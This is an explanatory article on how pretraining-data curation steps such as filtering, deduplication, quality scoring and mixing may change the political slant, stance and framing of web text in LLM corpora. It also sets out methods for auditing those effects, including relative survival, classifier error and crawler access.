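# How deduplication and quality filtering shape the political content of AI training data

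## How web text becomes training data

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, called its pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the web. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and releases them in periodic snapshots. Raw pages make poor training text because many are spam, error messages, lists of keywords or copies of other pages. The people who build a corpus therefore run the archive through a series of programs that filter pages, remove duplicates, score the remainder for quality and set how much of each kind to use. This process is usually called curation. Dolma 3, a large open corpus from late 2025, started with 252.6 billion web documents, of which only about one in eighty reached the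 final training mix.

Builders mostly choose these steps by benchmark score. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained more than 70 small models on differently curated text and kept the steps whose models scored best on eight tests of common sense and general knowledge. They also checked the finished corpus for bias by gender, religion and age, but not by politics. Any political tilt that curation introduces is therefore probably a side effect, and the benchmark scores would not reveal it.

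### One article, step by step

Suppose that a newspaper in Ohio publishes a 700-word report on a bill to cap yearly rent increases, and that four sister papers in the same chain run the same text. (The article is invented; the steps are real.)

A page enters the archive only if the crawler can fetch it, and some sites refuse the crawler. A snapshot of the crawl holds about three billion pages, and according to *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a paper on a model for Indian languages, about two billion of them had already appeared in earlier snapshots. If five newspapers run the same story about rent, all of them admit the crawler, and it visits each one three times, the archive holds fifteen copies.

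URL filtering uses only a page's address to exclude pornography, gambling and fraud, before any software opens the page. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on suspicious words in the address. They found that commonly used blocklists also caught popular blogging platforms, and that crude word rules could block medical and legal pages. The step removes few documents, only 0.9% according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models for which the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3.

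Text extraction converts a web page's code into plain text and removes menus, advertisements and footers. It changes nearly every document but deletes none. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared two dedicated extraction programs with the text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the output of either program scored at least 2.5 points higher on the paper's main benchmark average than models trained on Common Crawl's text files.

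Next, a small classifier estimates each page's language. The RefinedWeb team kept only English pages and dropped any page whose top language scored below 0.65. After this step, 48% of the original documents remained. The step removes far more when the target language isn't English. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model, reports that only 19 million of the 2.3 billion documents in one snapshot (0.83%) passed.

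Rule-based filters are then meant to separate prose from junk by surface features such as length, share of symbols and repeated lines. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the C4 corpus, gives an early list of such rules. They keep only lines that end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. They drop pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (usually a sign of code) and pages with any word from a list of obscenities. Under these rules, the body of the rent story would probably pass, but its headline would be removed because it has no full stop. Headlines can carry much of a story's slant, so the punctuation rule may affect political content, though how much is unknown. When the FineWeb team tried this rule, it removed around 30% of all tokens (the words and word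 pieces used to measure text), and they replaced it with a milder one. In RefinedWeb, the rules as a group cut the surviving 48% to 23%.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near-copies, such as the same story in five newspapers, most builders use MinHash, which estimates how much text two documents share by comparing short fingerprints. This step halved RefinedWeb again, to about 12% of the original crawl. How many of the fifteen copies of the rent story remain depends on how much of the archive is searched at once. The FineWeb team deduplicated each snapshot separately, which could leave three copies, one per snapshot, while a search across the whole archive could leave one.

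Many recent pipelines next apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by a rubric or by their similarity to chosen good text. This can be the harshest step. Li and colleagues kept only the top 10% of the documents that reached it. The RefinedWeb team left it out because they feared that a learned filter would introduce its own biases.

The last steps are mixing, which sets how much of each kind of text the model will train on, and upsampling, which repeats favoured text. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) includes three passes over Wikipedia for each pass over the whole corpus, which raised Wikipedia's share from about 0.8% to 1.5%. The Olmo 3 team sorted web pages into 24 topics, one of them politics, and each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. To set the topic weights, they trained many tiny models on different mixes and fitted a formula that predicted benchmark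 results from the mix. The chosen mix had a much larger share of science and software than the web does, which left a smaller combined share for other topics. Within each topic, they then dropped the bottom 40% by quality and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The rent story could therefore appear in the training data seven times or not at all. The topic classifier might also put it in the wrong topic, since about a fifth of the pages it labels as politics belong elsewhere.

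| Share of the crawl left after | RefinedWeb | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 48% | (runs late, among the rules) |
| Rule-based filters | 23% | 15% |
| Deduplication | about 12% | 3.8% |
| Quality scoring and mixing | (no such step) | 1.2% |

The two columns are only roughly comparable because the Dolma 3 figures are for documents throughout, while the RefinedWeb figures switch from documents to tokens after language identification.

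The order of the steps also varies. The first *Dolma* (2024) removed duplicate addresses and documents before applying any quality rules. A step's removal rate depends on what earlier steps have already removed. Language identification accounts for most of the first halving in RefinedWeb, but the English filter in Dolma 3 removed only 2.4% of the pool because the length, symbol and repetition rules had already removed about three quarters of the documents. Much of that was presumably foreign text, since the RefinedWeb paper warns that such rules, when tuned on English, remove too much in other languages.

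### The corpora

Eight corpora matter most for political audits, either because someone has measured them or because their recipes are public.

- C4 (2019) is the smallest: one snapshot, from April 2019, and a short list of rules. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 156 billion tokens in it.
- The Pile (2021) combines 22 sources, including books, court opinions, research papers and code. Common Crawl supplies only 18% of it.
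- RefinedWeb (2023) is web text alone, about five trillion tokens, of which 600 billion are public.
- FineWeb (2024) holds 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. Its pipeline had 36 trillion after the first filters and 20 trillion after deduplication.
- FineWeb-Edu (2024) is the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, 1.3 trillion tokens.
- DCLM (2024), short for DataComp-LM, is a testbed for curation methods with a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens. Its own recommended corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion.
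- Dolma 3 (2025) is the 5.9-trillion-token mix behind Olmo 3. Three quarters of it is web text, and most of the rest is academic PDFs and code.
- CulturaX (2023) is the multilingual one: 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, cleaned and merged from two older Common Crawl collections.

### Slant, stance and framing

"Political content" can mean several things, and a filter might change one and leave the others alone.

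Slant is the left or right leaning of a document or outlet, as scored by a stated method. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label each sampled document as left, right or neutral. The neutral label covered documents with no political content, such as a soup recipe, as well as centrist ones, such as a moderate essay on taxes. The models labeled only about one document in twenty as left or right.

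Stance is a narrower label that records whether a text supports or opposes a given policy, such as stricter limits on migration. An auditor can convert stances into slants using a table of conventions. For instance, Ceron and colleagues count support for a liberal society as left and opposition to it as right.

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress, and it affects what problem, cause or remedy a text suggests. In the rent bill example, one reporter opens with a nurse whose rent rose by a third in a year, then turns to landlords' profits. This presents the problem as high rents and the cause as landlords, so a cap looks like the natural remedy. Another opens with an empty lot and a zoning board that has refused permits for six years, which presents the problem as a shortage, the cause as planning law, and the remedy as building. Neither reporter has to say whether the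 bill should pass, so both articles might count as neutral in slant and stance.

Writers who take the same stance can also frame it differently. Two columnists may both oppose a rent cap, one because it infringes property rights and the other because it would leave poor tenants with fewer flats to choose from. A filter that removed every column of the second kind, and as many columns in favour of the cap, could still leave the numbers of left and right documents balanced.

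### Relative survival

For slant, at least, simple bookkeeping connects the crawl to the finished corpus. Let L be the number of left-leaning documents in the crawl and R the number of right-leaning ones. The raw left-to-right ratio is L/R. Suppose the first step keeps a share a₁ of the left-leaning documents and a share b₁ of the right-leaning ones. What remains is L × a₁ on the left and R × b₁ on the right, so the new ratio is (L/R) × (a₁/b₁). The fraction a₁/b₁ is the step's relative survival. Above 1, the step favours left-leaning text; below 1, it favours right-leaning text; at exactly 1 it leaves the ratio alone, however much it removes. Each later step multiplies the ratio again in the same way, which gives

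final ratio = raw ratio × (a₁/b₁) × (a₂/b₂) × … × (aₙ/bₙ)

Here is the identity at work on invented numbers.

| | Left | Right | Ratio | Relative survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1.50 | |
| Step 1 keeps 40% of left, 50% of right | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| Step 2 keeps 50% of each | 30,000 | 25,000 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| Step 3 keeps 52% of left, 40% of right | 15,600 | 10,000 | 1.56 | 1.3 |

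Two of the three steps tilt the corpus noticeably, but in opposite directions, so their effects almost cancel (0.8 × 1.0 × 1.3 = 1.04). An auditor who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that curation had almost no effect. An auditor who had only the last row might blame the filters for a skew that came almost entirely from the crawl. The final ratio alone cannot show whether the filters are neutral, because 1.56 could also result from a balanced crawl and filters that favour the left, or from a crawl at 3.0 and filters that favour the right by almost two to one.

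The identity always holds if the auditor applies the same labels and the same unit of counting at every stage. It also covers upsampling if the auditor counts copies, in which case a step can "keep" more than 100%. The relative survival of a single step is less reliable because it depends on the step's place in the order. If two rules would each delete the same 20 of 100 right-leaning pages and nothing else, the one that runs first gets a relative survival of 1.25 and the other gets 1.0. Reversing the order swaps these values but leaves their product unchanged.

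A filter's measured effect also depends on whether it is counted in documents or tokens. Dodge and colleagues published versions of C4 with and without its banned-word filter, and comparing their totals shows that the filter removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens, since a long page has more chances to contain a banned word. If long pages lean differently from short ones, relative survival under the same filter will differ between the two measures.

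## How to measure the political effect of a filter

To calculate relative survival, an auditor counts the left-leaning and right-leaning documents that enter a filter and those that leave it. This requires choosing a unit to count, a way to label its political leaning, and a baseline for comparison. These choices can affect the result more than the filter does.

### The unit

The outlet is the easiest unit for measuring slant, because most web corpora store each page's address and a program can match the site against a list of ratings without opening the text. This method gives a newspaper's crossword the same label as its editorials, and it fails on The Pile, which has no page addresses. Articles from one outlet also differ in slant. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, scored nearly all the hard news that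 the top 100 US outlets put online in 2019. They found that the gap between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook arose partly because each side chose congenial articles within the same outlets. A filter could also favor some of an outlet's articles over others. If it kept a newspaper's court reports and dropped its columns, a count by outlet would show fewer pages from that newspaper but no change in their slant.

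Counting documents avoids this problem, but a person or a program has to read each one. It makes sense to report both document and token counts, because a filter can remove very different shares of each, as C4's banned-word filter did.

Stance has to be counted separately for each policy. Ceron and colleagues summarise it as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. If 300 documents support a rent cap and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.5. If a filter leaves 30 and 20, the score drops to 0.2. The filter has kept 10% of the supporting documents and 20% of the opposing ones, so the relative survival of support is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Counts by policy can reveal shifts that cancel out in the overall left-to-right ratio, for example when a filter removes left-leaning text about housing and an equal amount of right-leaning text about migration.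 Frames are harder to count and are discussed below.

### Labels for outlets

Staff at the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) read an outlet's editorial content and judge its position on 16 subjects, including abortion, taxes and immigration. They then place the outlet on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) extracted 5,877 of these ratings in *LLMs Left, right, and center*. The ratings cover many news outlets but only a tiny part of the web, and the scale reflects American politics.

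Audience scores cover more sites. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored each site by who shared links to it, from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). They dropped sites with fewer than 50 shares. The scores cover 19,022 sites, but according to *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), they include only 2,584 of 11,902 news sites, or 22%. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, offer a larger successor, with 129,127 sites and a panel of more than 1.5 million accounts. Their score is

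(r − d)/(r + d)

where r is the share of the panel's Republicans who posted a link to the site, and d the share of its Democrats.

The formula compares the proportion of each party's panel members who shared a site, so a site can score zero without being politically neutral or having an evenly split audience. If a panel has 600,000 Democrats and 400,000 Republicans, and 1,200 Democrats and 800 Republicans share a site, both proportions are 0.2% and the score is zero, although 60% of the sharers are Democrats. CNN's score of −0.132 means that Republicans shared it at about three quarters of the Democratic rate. A score of 0.5, which some auditors use as the threshold for "hyperpartisan", means that one party's rate is three times the other's.

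An audience score also doesn't directly measure a site's content. Yang and colleagues compared their scores with other scales on the sites they had in common, using rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.94 with three other audience-based scales, but 0.77 with MBFC, 0.74 with the rating company AllSides, and only 0.49 with one set of crowdsourced ratings. The panel's data end in April 2022, so scores may be outdated for sites that have since changed owners or readers.

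The choice between these labels can change the size of the measured effect. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) used both to measure hyperpartisan text in FineWeb releases from 2020 and 2025. With MBFC labels, the combined left and right share rose from 38.2% to 47.2%, an increase of nearly a quarter. With audience scores, it rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, an increase of about an eighth.

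Language models can also rate outlets, but their ratings differ somewhat from people's. Hernandes and Corsi gave GPT-4 only the web addresses and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between its ratings and MBFC's. GPT-4 declined to rate about two thirds of the sites. It tended to skip those that MBFC places in the centre, which made the remainder look more polarised than the full list. Its ratings were also slightly to the left of MBFC's, by 0.08 of a step on average. GPT-4 could tell left-wing outlets from right-wing ones, but it could hardly rank the outlets that MBFC puts on the left, where the correlation fell to 0.12.

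The differences are larger for credibility. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023, revised 2025) had nine models rate 7,523 news sites. Relative to human experts, seven of the nine rated left-leaning sources more generously than right-leaning ones. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern against the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites: models tended to misjudge right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centre and left-leaning ones as reliable. These results concern credibility rather than slant, so they don't give an error rate for slant labels, but they do undermine the common practice of checking one model's labels with a second model. Yang and Menczer's models agreed with one another much more (0.79 on average) than with the experts (0.50), so a second model that confirms the first may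 be making the same mistake.

### Labels for documents

Human labels are the usual reference, but they are slow to produce. For StancePol, a set of 200 documents from the Dolma corpus, Ceron and colleagues had two people label each document's stance on eight policies. One of them, an outside annotator, needed 22 hours. At that pace, one person would need about eleven years of full-time work to label 200,000 documents, though a single slant label would take less time than eight stances. The annotators also disagreed on some labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.655 and ranged from 0.483 for restrictive financial policy to 0.887 for environmental protection.

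Language models are fast enough, since one graphics processor labelled about 100,000 documents a day for the same team. Estimates of their accuracy vary widely. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models to sort 12,000 news articles, split equally between left, right and centre. The best model was right 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and all the commercial models overused the centre label. But Ceron and colleagues point out that the labels in this collection are based on the outlet, not on a reading of each article. If so, a model would be marked wrong for sensibly labelling a plain court report from a left-leaning paper "centre".

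Models do better when people have coded the text itself. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models scored 250 television news segments that people had also scored. The three proprietary models' scores accounted for 82% to 84% of the variation in the average human scores, and the two open-weight models' scores accounted for about 75%. Television news is easier to score than a web crawl because nearly every segment has some political content.

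Models agree more on which way a text leans than on where neutral ends and partisan begins. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) had several models rate encyclopedia articles for bias. They gave the same rating only 24% of the time, but came within one point 88% of the time. An auditor who uses one model for the count before filtering and another for the count after could therefore mistake a difference between the models for an effect of the filter.

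The name of a source can also change how a model judges a text. Researchers at the University of Zurich collected 192,000 judgements that four models made about texts. The models agreed more than 90% of the time when they saw only the text, but agreement fell when the researchers attributed the texts to a person of a given nationality or to another model. The experiment did not test newspaper names, but removing outlet names, bylines and addresses before labelling is an easy precaution.

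### What labelling errors do to a ratio

Ceron and colleagues have published the most detailed validation of a slant classifier for training data. Their classifier combined labels from two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. If one model labeled a document left or right and the other labeled it neutral, the classifier used the partisan label. If one labeled it left and the other right, the classifier used Gemma's label.

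The main test set, NewsLean, comes from Braghieri and colleagues. It has 4,434 articles from the 94 most visited US news outlets of 2019. Two annotators with postgraduate degrees rated the articles from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third settled disagreements. Ceron and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as left, 3.5 to 4.5 as neutral and 5 to 7 as right. They then discarded more than half of the neutral articles to match the number of left ones.

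For a second test they used StancePol, whose documents include blogs and other web pages. They converted its stances into slants and kept only documents whose stances all had the same slant.

| | Recall | Precision | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsLean, left | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1,148 |
| NewsLean, neutral | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1,148 |
| NewsLean, right | 0.75 | 0.80 | 627 |
| StancePol, left | 0.81 | 0.97 | 81 |
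| StancePol, right | 0.89 | 0.85 | 64 |

Recall is the share of truly left (or right) documents that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its left (or right) labels that are correct. In both tests the classifier missed a larger share of left documents than of right ones, which makes a corpus look less left-leaning than it is. If missed documents were the only error, the measured left-to-right ratio would be the true ratio multiplied by left recall over right recall. With the NewsLean figures this factor is 0.59/0.75 = 0.79, so a true ratio of 2.0 would be measured as 1.57. With the StancePol figures it is 0.91, and the same true ratio would be measured as 1.82.

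Dividing by the classifier's recall of 0.79 doesn't give a corrected figure, because the classifier also labels some neutral documents as left or right. On NewsLean, it did this to 14% of neutral articles. If it did the same in Dolma 3, where the great majority of documents are neutral, about 13% of the corpus would carry a false partisan label. But it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right, correct labels included, so the false-alarm rate there must be far lower. This is because the neutral articles in NewsLean are news stories, often about politics, while many neutral documents in training sets have nothing to do with politics. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents from six training sets by topic, the largest groups included casual conversation, arithmetic problems and cancer studies. StancePol can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate either, because its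 slant version has no neutral documents. And if the false-alarm rate doesn't transfer from NewsLean to a corpus, there's little reason to expect recall to transfer.

Even a low false positive rate distorts the measured ratio when most documents are neutral. Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 documents are truly left and 2,000 are truly right. At the NewsLean recall rates, the classifier finds 2,360 and 1,500 of them, a ratio of 1.57. If it also mislabels 1% of the 94,000 neutral documents, half in each direction, each side gains 470 and the measured ratio falls to 2,830/1,970 = 1.44.

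Relative survival is less sensitive to classifier errors than the ratio. If the classifier finds 59% of left-leaning documents both before and after the filter, that 59% cancels. But this works only if the errors are unrelated to the filter. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of left-leaning documents and 10% of right-leaning ones, but selects for professional news writing, so that its input resembles StancePol and its output resembles NewsLean. The classifier's recall then drops from 0.81 to 0.59 on left-leaning documents and from 0.89 to 0.75 on right-leaning ones. The measured relative survival is (0.59/0.81)/(0.75/0.89) = 0.86, so the filter appears to favor right-leaning documents even though it keeps both sides at the same rate.

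False alarms don't cancel out either, because they are neutral documents and survive at the neutral rate. This pulls the measured relative survival towards 1. In the example of 100,000 documents, if the filter keeps 12% of left, 8% of right and 10% of neutral documents, the true relative survival is 1.5 but the measured one is 1.38.

An auditor needs the political classifier's error rates on the pool under study, measured separately for the documents that the filter keeps and those it drops. One reasonable check is to have people read 200 documents from each predicted label on each side of the filter, or 1,200 in all. This gives decent estimates of precision but poor estimates of how many political documents are mislabelled as neutral. If 1% of the neutral-labelled documents are left-leaning, for example, a sample of 200 will contain only about two of them. The auditor could find more by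 sampling extra neutral-labelled documents on political topics, but would then need to reweight the results to correct for the oversampling.

### The baseline

A filter's effect is a comparison between its input and its output, so the baseline for that question is the pool that entered the filter. Other baselines answer other questions. Suppose that a filtered corpus has 1.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the unfiltered pool had 2.0. The filter's relative survival is 0.8, which favours the right. If people's reading splits 1.3 to 1, the corpus still has more left-leaning text than readers choose, and if the population splits evenly, the excess is larger. "The filter favours the right" and "the corpus leans left" can both be true. (Which baseline a builder ought to aim for is a separate matter, for a later section.)

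The raw crawl is the right starting pool only for the first filter. It also isn't a neutral sample of the web, because some sites block the crawler.

Readership data are hard to get for individual sites. Google publishes a list of the million most visited sites, which account for 95% of page loads in Chrome, but it gives broad popularity bands rather than visit counts. Sharing data are more detailed but describe a less representative group. Yang and colleagues' panel is younger than registered voters and has slightly too few Republicans. Its Democrats also shared a wider range of sites, an average of 74.9 each compared with 54.5 for Republicans. A population baseline, such as party registration or vote share, needs no web data but assumes that the politics of the text should match those of voters, including people who read and write little online. It also compares an English-language corpus,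 with writers in many countries, to the politics of one country.

The number of left- and right-leaning outlets is the easiest baseline to compute, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because it depends on who made the list. Ceron and colleagues used the 94 NewsLean outlets to check their classifier against page addresses, and counted 74 as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning, a left-to-right ratio of 3.7. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85% of the matched documents in Dolma 3, but they already made up 79% of the list. The MBFC ratings that Hernandes and Corsi extracted lean the other way, with 556 left or far left and 1,162 right or far right, a ratio of 0.48. MBFC says its list was roughly balanced until it began taking requests from users, who mostly ask about right-leaning sites.

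### A before-and-after test on FineWeb

The cleanest design applies one filter to one pool and labels every document once. FineWeb suits this design well because the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu is public. The FineWeb team had a language model score about half a million text snippets for educational quality, then trained a smaller model to score the rest. Pages scoring at least 3 out of 5 went into FineWeb-Edu. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, on average, 8.3% of FineWeb's tokens met this threshold before 2022, and 9.7% since.

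1. Draw 200,000 documents at random from FineWeb.
2. Score each with the educational classifier and record whether it reaches 3.
3. Remove outlet names and addresses, then label each document's slant with a classifier that does not see the score.
4. Count left and right documents in the full sample and among those that pass.
5. Divide the left pass rate by the right pass rate.

Each document is labelled once and keeps that label whether it passes or fails the filter, so differences between labelling runs cannot affect the result. The test isolates the effect of the educational filter, but only on text that passed FineWeb's earlier filters.

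How precise would it be? Suppose that 3.5% of the sample is left-leaning and 2% right-leaning, which gives L = 7,000 and R = 4,000. If the filter keeps 10% of each, 700 and 400 remain. With a for the left pass rate and b for the right one, the standard error of the logarithm of a/b is approximately

√[(1 − a)/(aL) + (1 − b)/(bR)] = √(0.9/700 + 0.9/400) = 0.059

Multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% interval gives 0.117, or about 12% in either direction. A measured relative survival of 1.0 would be compatible with true values from 0.89 to 1.12. If instead 770 left and 360 right documents passed, relative survival would be 11%/9% = 1.22, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.38. That would be good evidence that the filter favors left documents, but only a rough estimate of how much.

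Almost all of the uncertainty comes from how few partisan documents pass the filter. With the same design, an auditor would need more than 1.1 million documents to narrow the margin to 5%. Because the educational classifier is much smaller than the models that label slant, an auditor could instead use it to score a large pool first, then label 100,000 documents that passed and 100,000 that failed, and weight the two groups to match their real proportions. With the same pass rates, this shrinks the margin from 12% to about 7% without labelling more documents.

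These figures treat documents as independent, but pages from one site share authors, templates and politics, and tend to pass or fail together. Ceron and colleagues' check by outlet illustrates how much this can matter. In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of documents and right-leaning ones 0.20%, a gap of 0.89 percentage points. When Ceron and colleagues resampled whole sites instead of single documents, the lower bound on the gap was 0.52 points. It would have been about 0.86 if all 474,000 documents had been independent, so clustering made the margin more than ten times as wide. That is close to a worst case, because every page of an outlet carries the same label and a few big outlets dominate the count. Clustering should widen the margin less when each document has its own slant label, but the 12% is still a minimum. An auditor should resample by site, and also repeat the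 calculation without the largest sites to check whether the result depends on one of them.

Researchers can also use the scores to compare relative survival at cut-offs of 2, 3 and 4 points. This would show whether a political tilt grows as the filter becomes stricter, which matters to anyone who plans to change the cut-off.

### Topic and genre

If the test finds a tilt, the filter may be responding to ideology or to something else that differs between left-leaning and right-leaning text, such as its topics. Ceron and colleagues found that renewable energy, affordable housing and gender equality appeared more in left-leaning text, while taxation, Christianity and gun laws appeared more in right-leaning text. A hypothetical filter that prefers scientific explanation would therefore keep more left-leaning text even if it did not respond to opinion.

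| | Left kept | Right kept | Relative survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 1.0 |
| Religion and guns | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 125 of 2,500 (5%) | 1.0 |
| Both together | 650 of 4,000 (16.3%) | 225 of 3,000 (7.5%) | 2.2 |

Within each topic, the filter keeps left- and right-leaning text at the same rate, but across all topics left-leaning text survives at more than twice the rate of right-leaning text. To separate the effect of political lean from the effects of topic and genre, an auditor groups documents into cells by topic and genre (news report, opinion column, press release, forum post), computes the relative survival of left- and right-leaning text in each cell, and takes a weighted average across cells. The Mantel–Haenszel formula, which epidemiologists use for the same purpose, gives less weight to cells with few documents.

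Sorting documents by both topic and genre quickly leaves few in each cell. Crossing Olmo 3's 24 topics with four genres gives 96 cells, so 400 surviving right-leaning documents would average about four per cell. Half a dozen broad groups are more realistic. A regression that uses a document's slant, topic, genre and length to predict whether it passes the filter would make better use of the data, but it assumes that these influences combine in a simple way.

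Auditors should report both the raw and adjusted figures. In the example, a model trained on the filter's output would still get far less right-leaning text, whatever the reason. Adjustment can also remove part of what the auditor wants to measure, because the choice of subject is political. The NewsLean annotators were told to consider which issues an article covers, so the slant labels already partly reflect topic.

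Rewriting texts tests the filter's response to a political position more directly than the count does. An auditor takes a column in favour of a rent cap, writes a version opposing the cap with the same length, structure and reading level, and scores both with the filter. A consistent difference over several hundred pairs would be strong evidence that the filter reacts to the position. It would not show how much real text is affected, so this test complements the count.

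### Framing

To measure framing, an auditor needs a set of categories. The best-known set comes from the Media Frames Corpus, which Dallas Card and colleagues published in 2015. Its annotators read US newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, marked passages that used any of 15 general frames, and chose a main frame for each article. The frames include economics, fairness and equality, legality, and quality of life. An auditor can train or prompt a classifier to recognize these frames and then compute survival for each one, as for left and right.

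In the rent example from the previous section, the report that opens with a nurse's rising rent would probably count as quality of life, the column objecting that a cap infringes property rights as legality, and the column warning of a shortage of flats as economics. Comparing how often the legality and economics frames survive among articles that oppose a cap holds stance constant and shows whether the filter removes one kind of argument more often than the other. But the categories are broad enough that a writer who blames landlords' profits and one who blames a lack of building could both be counted under "economics", although they point to opposite remedies. An audit of policy debates would therefore benefit from also recording the problem, cause and remedy that each article presents.

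A random sample contains too few pages to measure how a filter changes the framing of an issue that few pages discuss. If one page in a thousand discusses rent policy, a sample of 200,000 has about 200 such pages, and a filter that keeps 10% leaves about 20 to divide among the frames. The auditor has to search the pool for the issue first, and check that the search terms don't favour one side, since "rent control" and "tenant protection" will find different articles.

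Counting which words occur together requires no categories. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took five million FineWeb sentences each from sites with left-wing, right-wing and balanced audiences. They counted how often each pair of words appeared in the same sentence, and used a chi-square test to find pairs that were unusually common on partisan sites. The typical words near "immigrant" were "Republicans", "border" and "detention" on left-wing sites, and "illegal", "border" and "Trump" on right-wing sites. The typical words near "transgender" were "people", "LGBTQ" and "rights" on the left, and "children", "women" and "school" on the right.

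The same method can compare the text a filter keeps with the text it drops. Suppose an auditor takes 10,000 sentences containing "rent" from each, and "landlord" appears in 900 of the kept sentences and 600 of the dropped ones. "Landlord" is then 1.5 times as common in the kept sentences, and chi-square is 65, far above the 3.8 needed for significance when testing a single pair. With ten times as many sentences and the same proportions, chi-square would be 650, but the ratio would still be 1.5. Chi-square measures how sure one can be that a difference exists, not how large it is, and with millions of sentences almost every difference is significant. A list of pairs should therefore also give the ratios, and it should use a stricter threshold because the test runs on so many pairs.

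Some word pairs have little to do with framing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's lists include "Fox" with "News" and "Student" with "Yale", which probably reflect the names of particular sites and institutions. Holding one word constant, such as "rent", removes some differences of topic, and deleting names and repeated page text removes more. Somebody still has to read a sample of the sentences, because the counts cannot capture attitude. "Illegal" stands next to "immigrant" both in an article that uses the phrase and in one that objects to it.

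## Which outlets can be crawled

An outlet's text reaches the first filter only if Common Crawl's software selects its pages, the outlet allows the crawler, and the articles aren't behind a paywall. Some AI companies also pay publishers for text that open corpora lack. Any of these factors can favour some outlets over others before curation starts.

### How Common Crawl picks pages

Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer. The organisation keeps a database of known addresses, which held 25 billion in August 2023, about eight times as many as one crawl fetches. Since 2017 the choice has depended mostly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other sites link to a domain. For a domain x, the score is

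H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

where the sum runs over all other domains y, and d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A domain that links directly adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and so on.

Suppose 92,000 domains lead to a city newspaper, 2,000 of them directly, 30,000 in two steps and 60,000 in three. Its score is 2,000 + 15,000 + 20,000 = 37,000. The same 92,000 domains lead to a young partisan site, but only 200 directly, 12,000 in two steps and 79,800 in three, so it scores 200 + 6,000 + 26,600 = 32,800. The newspaper has ten times as many direct links but a score only 13% higher. A link from a hobby blog counts as much as one from a national broadcaster, unlike in Google's PageRank.

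Each page inherits its domain's score. The software gives extra priority to pages that are new or that it hasn't fetched for a while, and the monthly quota sets the cut-off. A high score therefore puts a domain in more crawls, with more of its pages fetched. The crawler still takes only a sample of each site, so a newspaper can be in Common Crawl with only a small part of its articles.

Baack did not test whether this ranking favours either political side. The ranking probably favours long-established outlets that many sites cite over new outlets of any leaning. Common Crawl publishes the scores, so an auditor could compare them with outlet ratings.

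### robots.txt, server blocks and paywalls

A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away with robots.txt, a text file that lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should not fetch. The convention dates from 1994, and compliance is voluntary. The Ohio newspaper with the rent story could admit Google's search crawler but exclude GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, and CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl. Only the rule for CCBot matters for a corpus made from Common Crawl, but most headline figures on blocking are for GPTBot. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found fairly similar rates for the two in August and September 2025, when 10.6% of the million most visited sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked CCBot.

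Some sites also block crawlers at the server by returning an error when a request carries a crawler's name. Counts of robots.txt files don't include these blocks.

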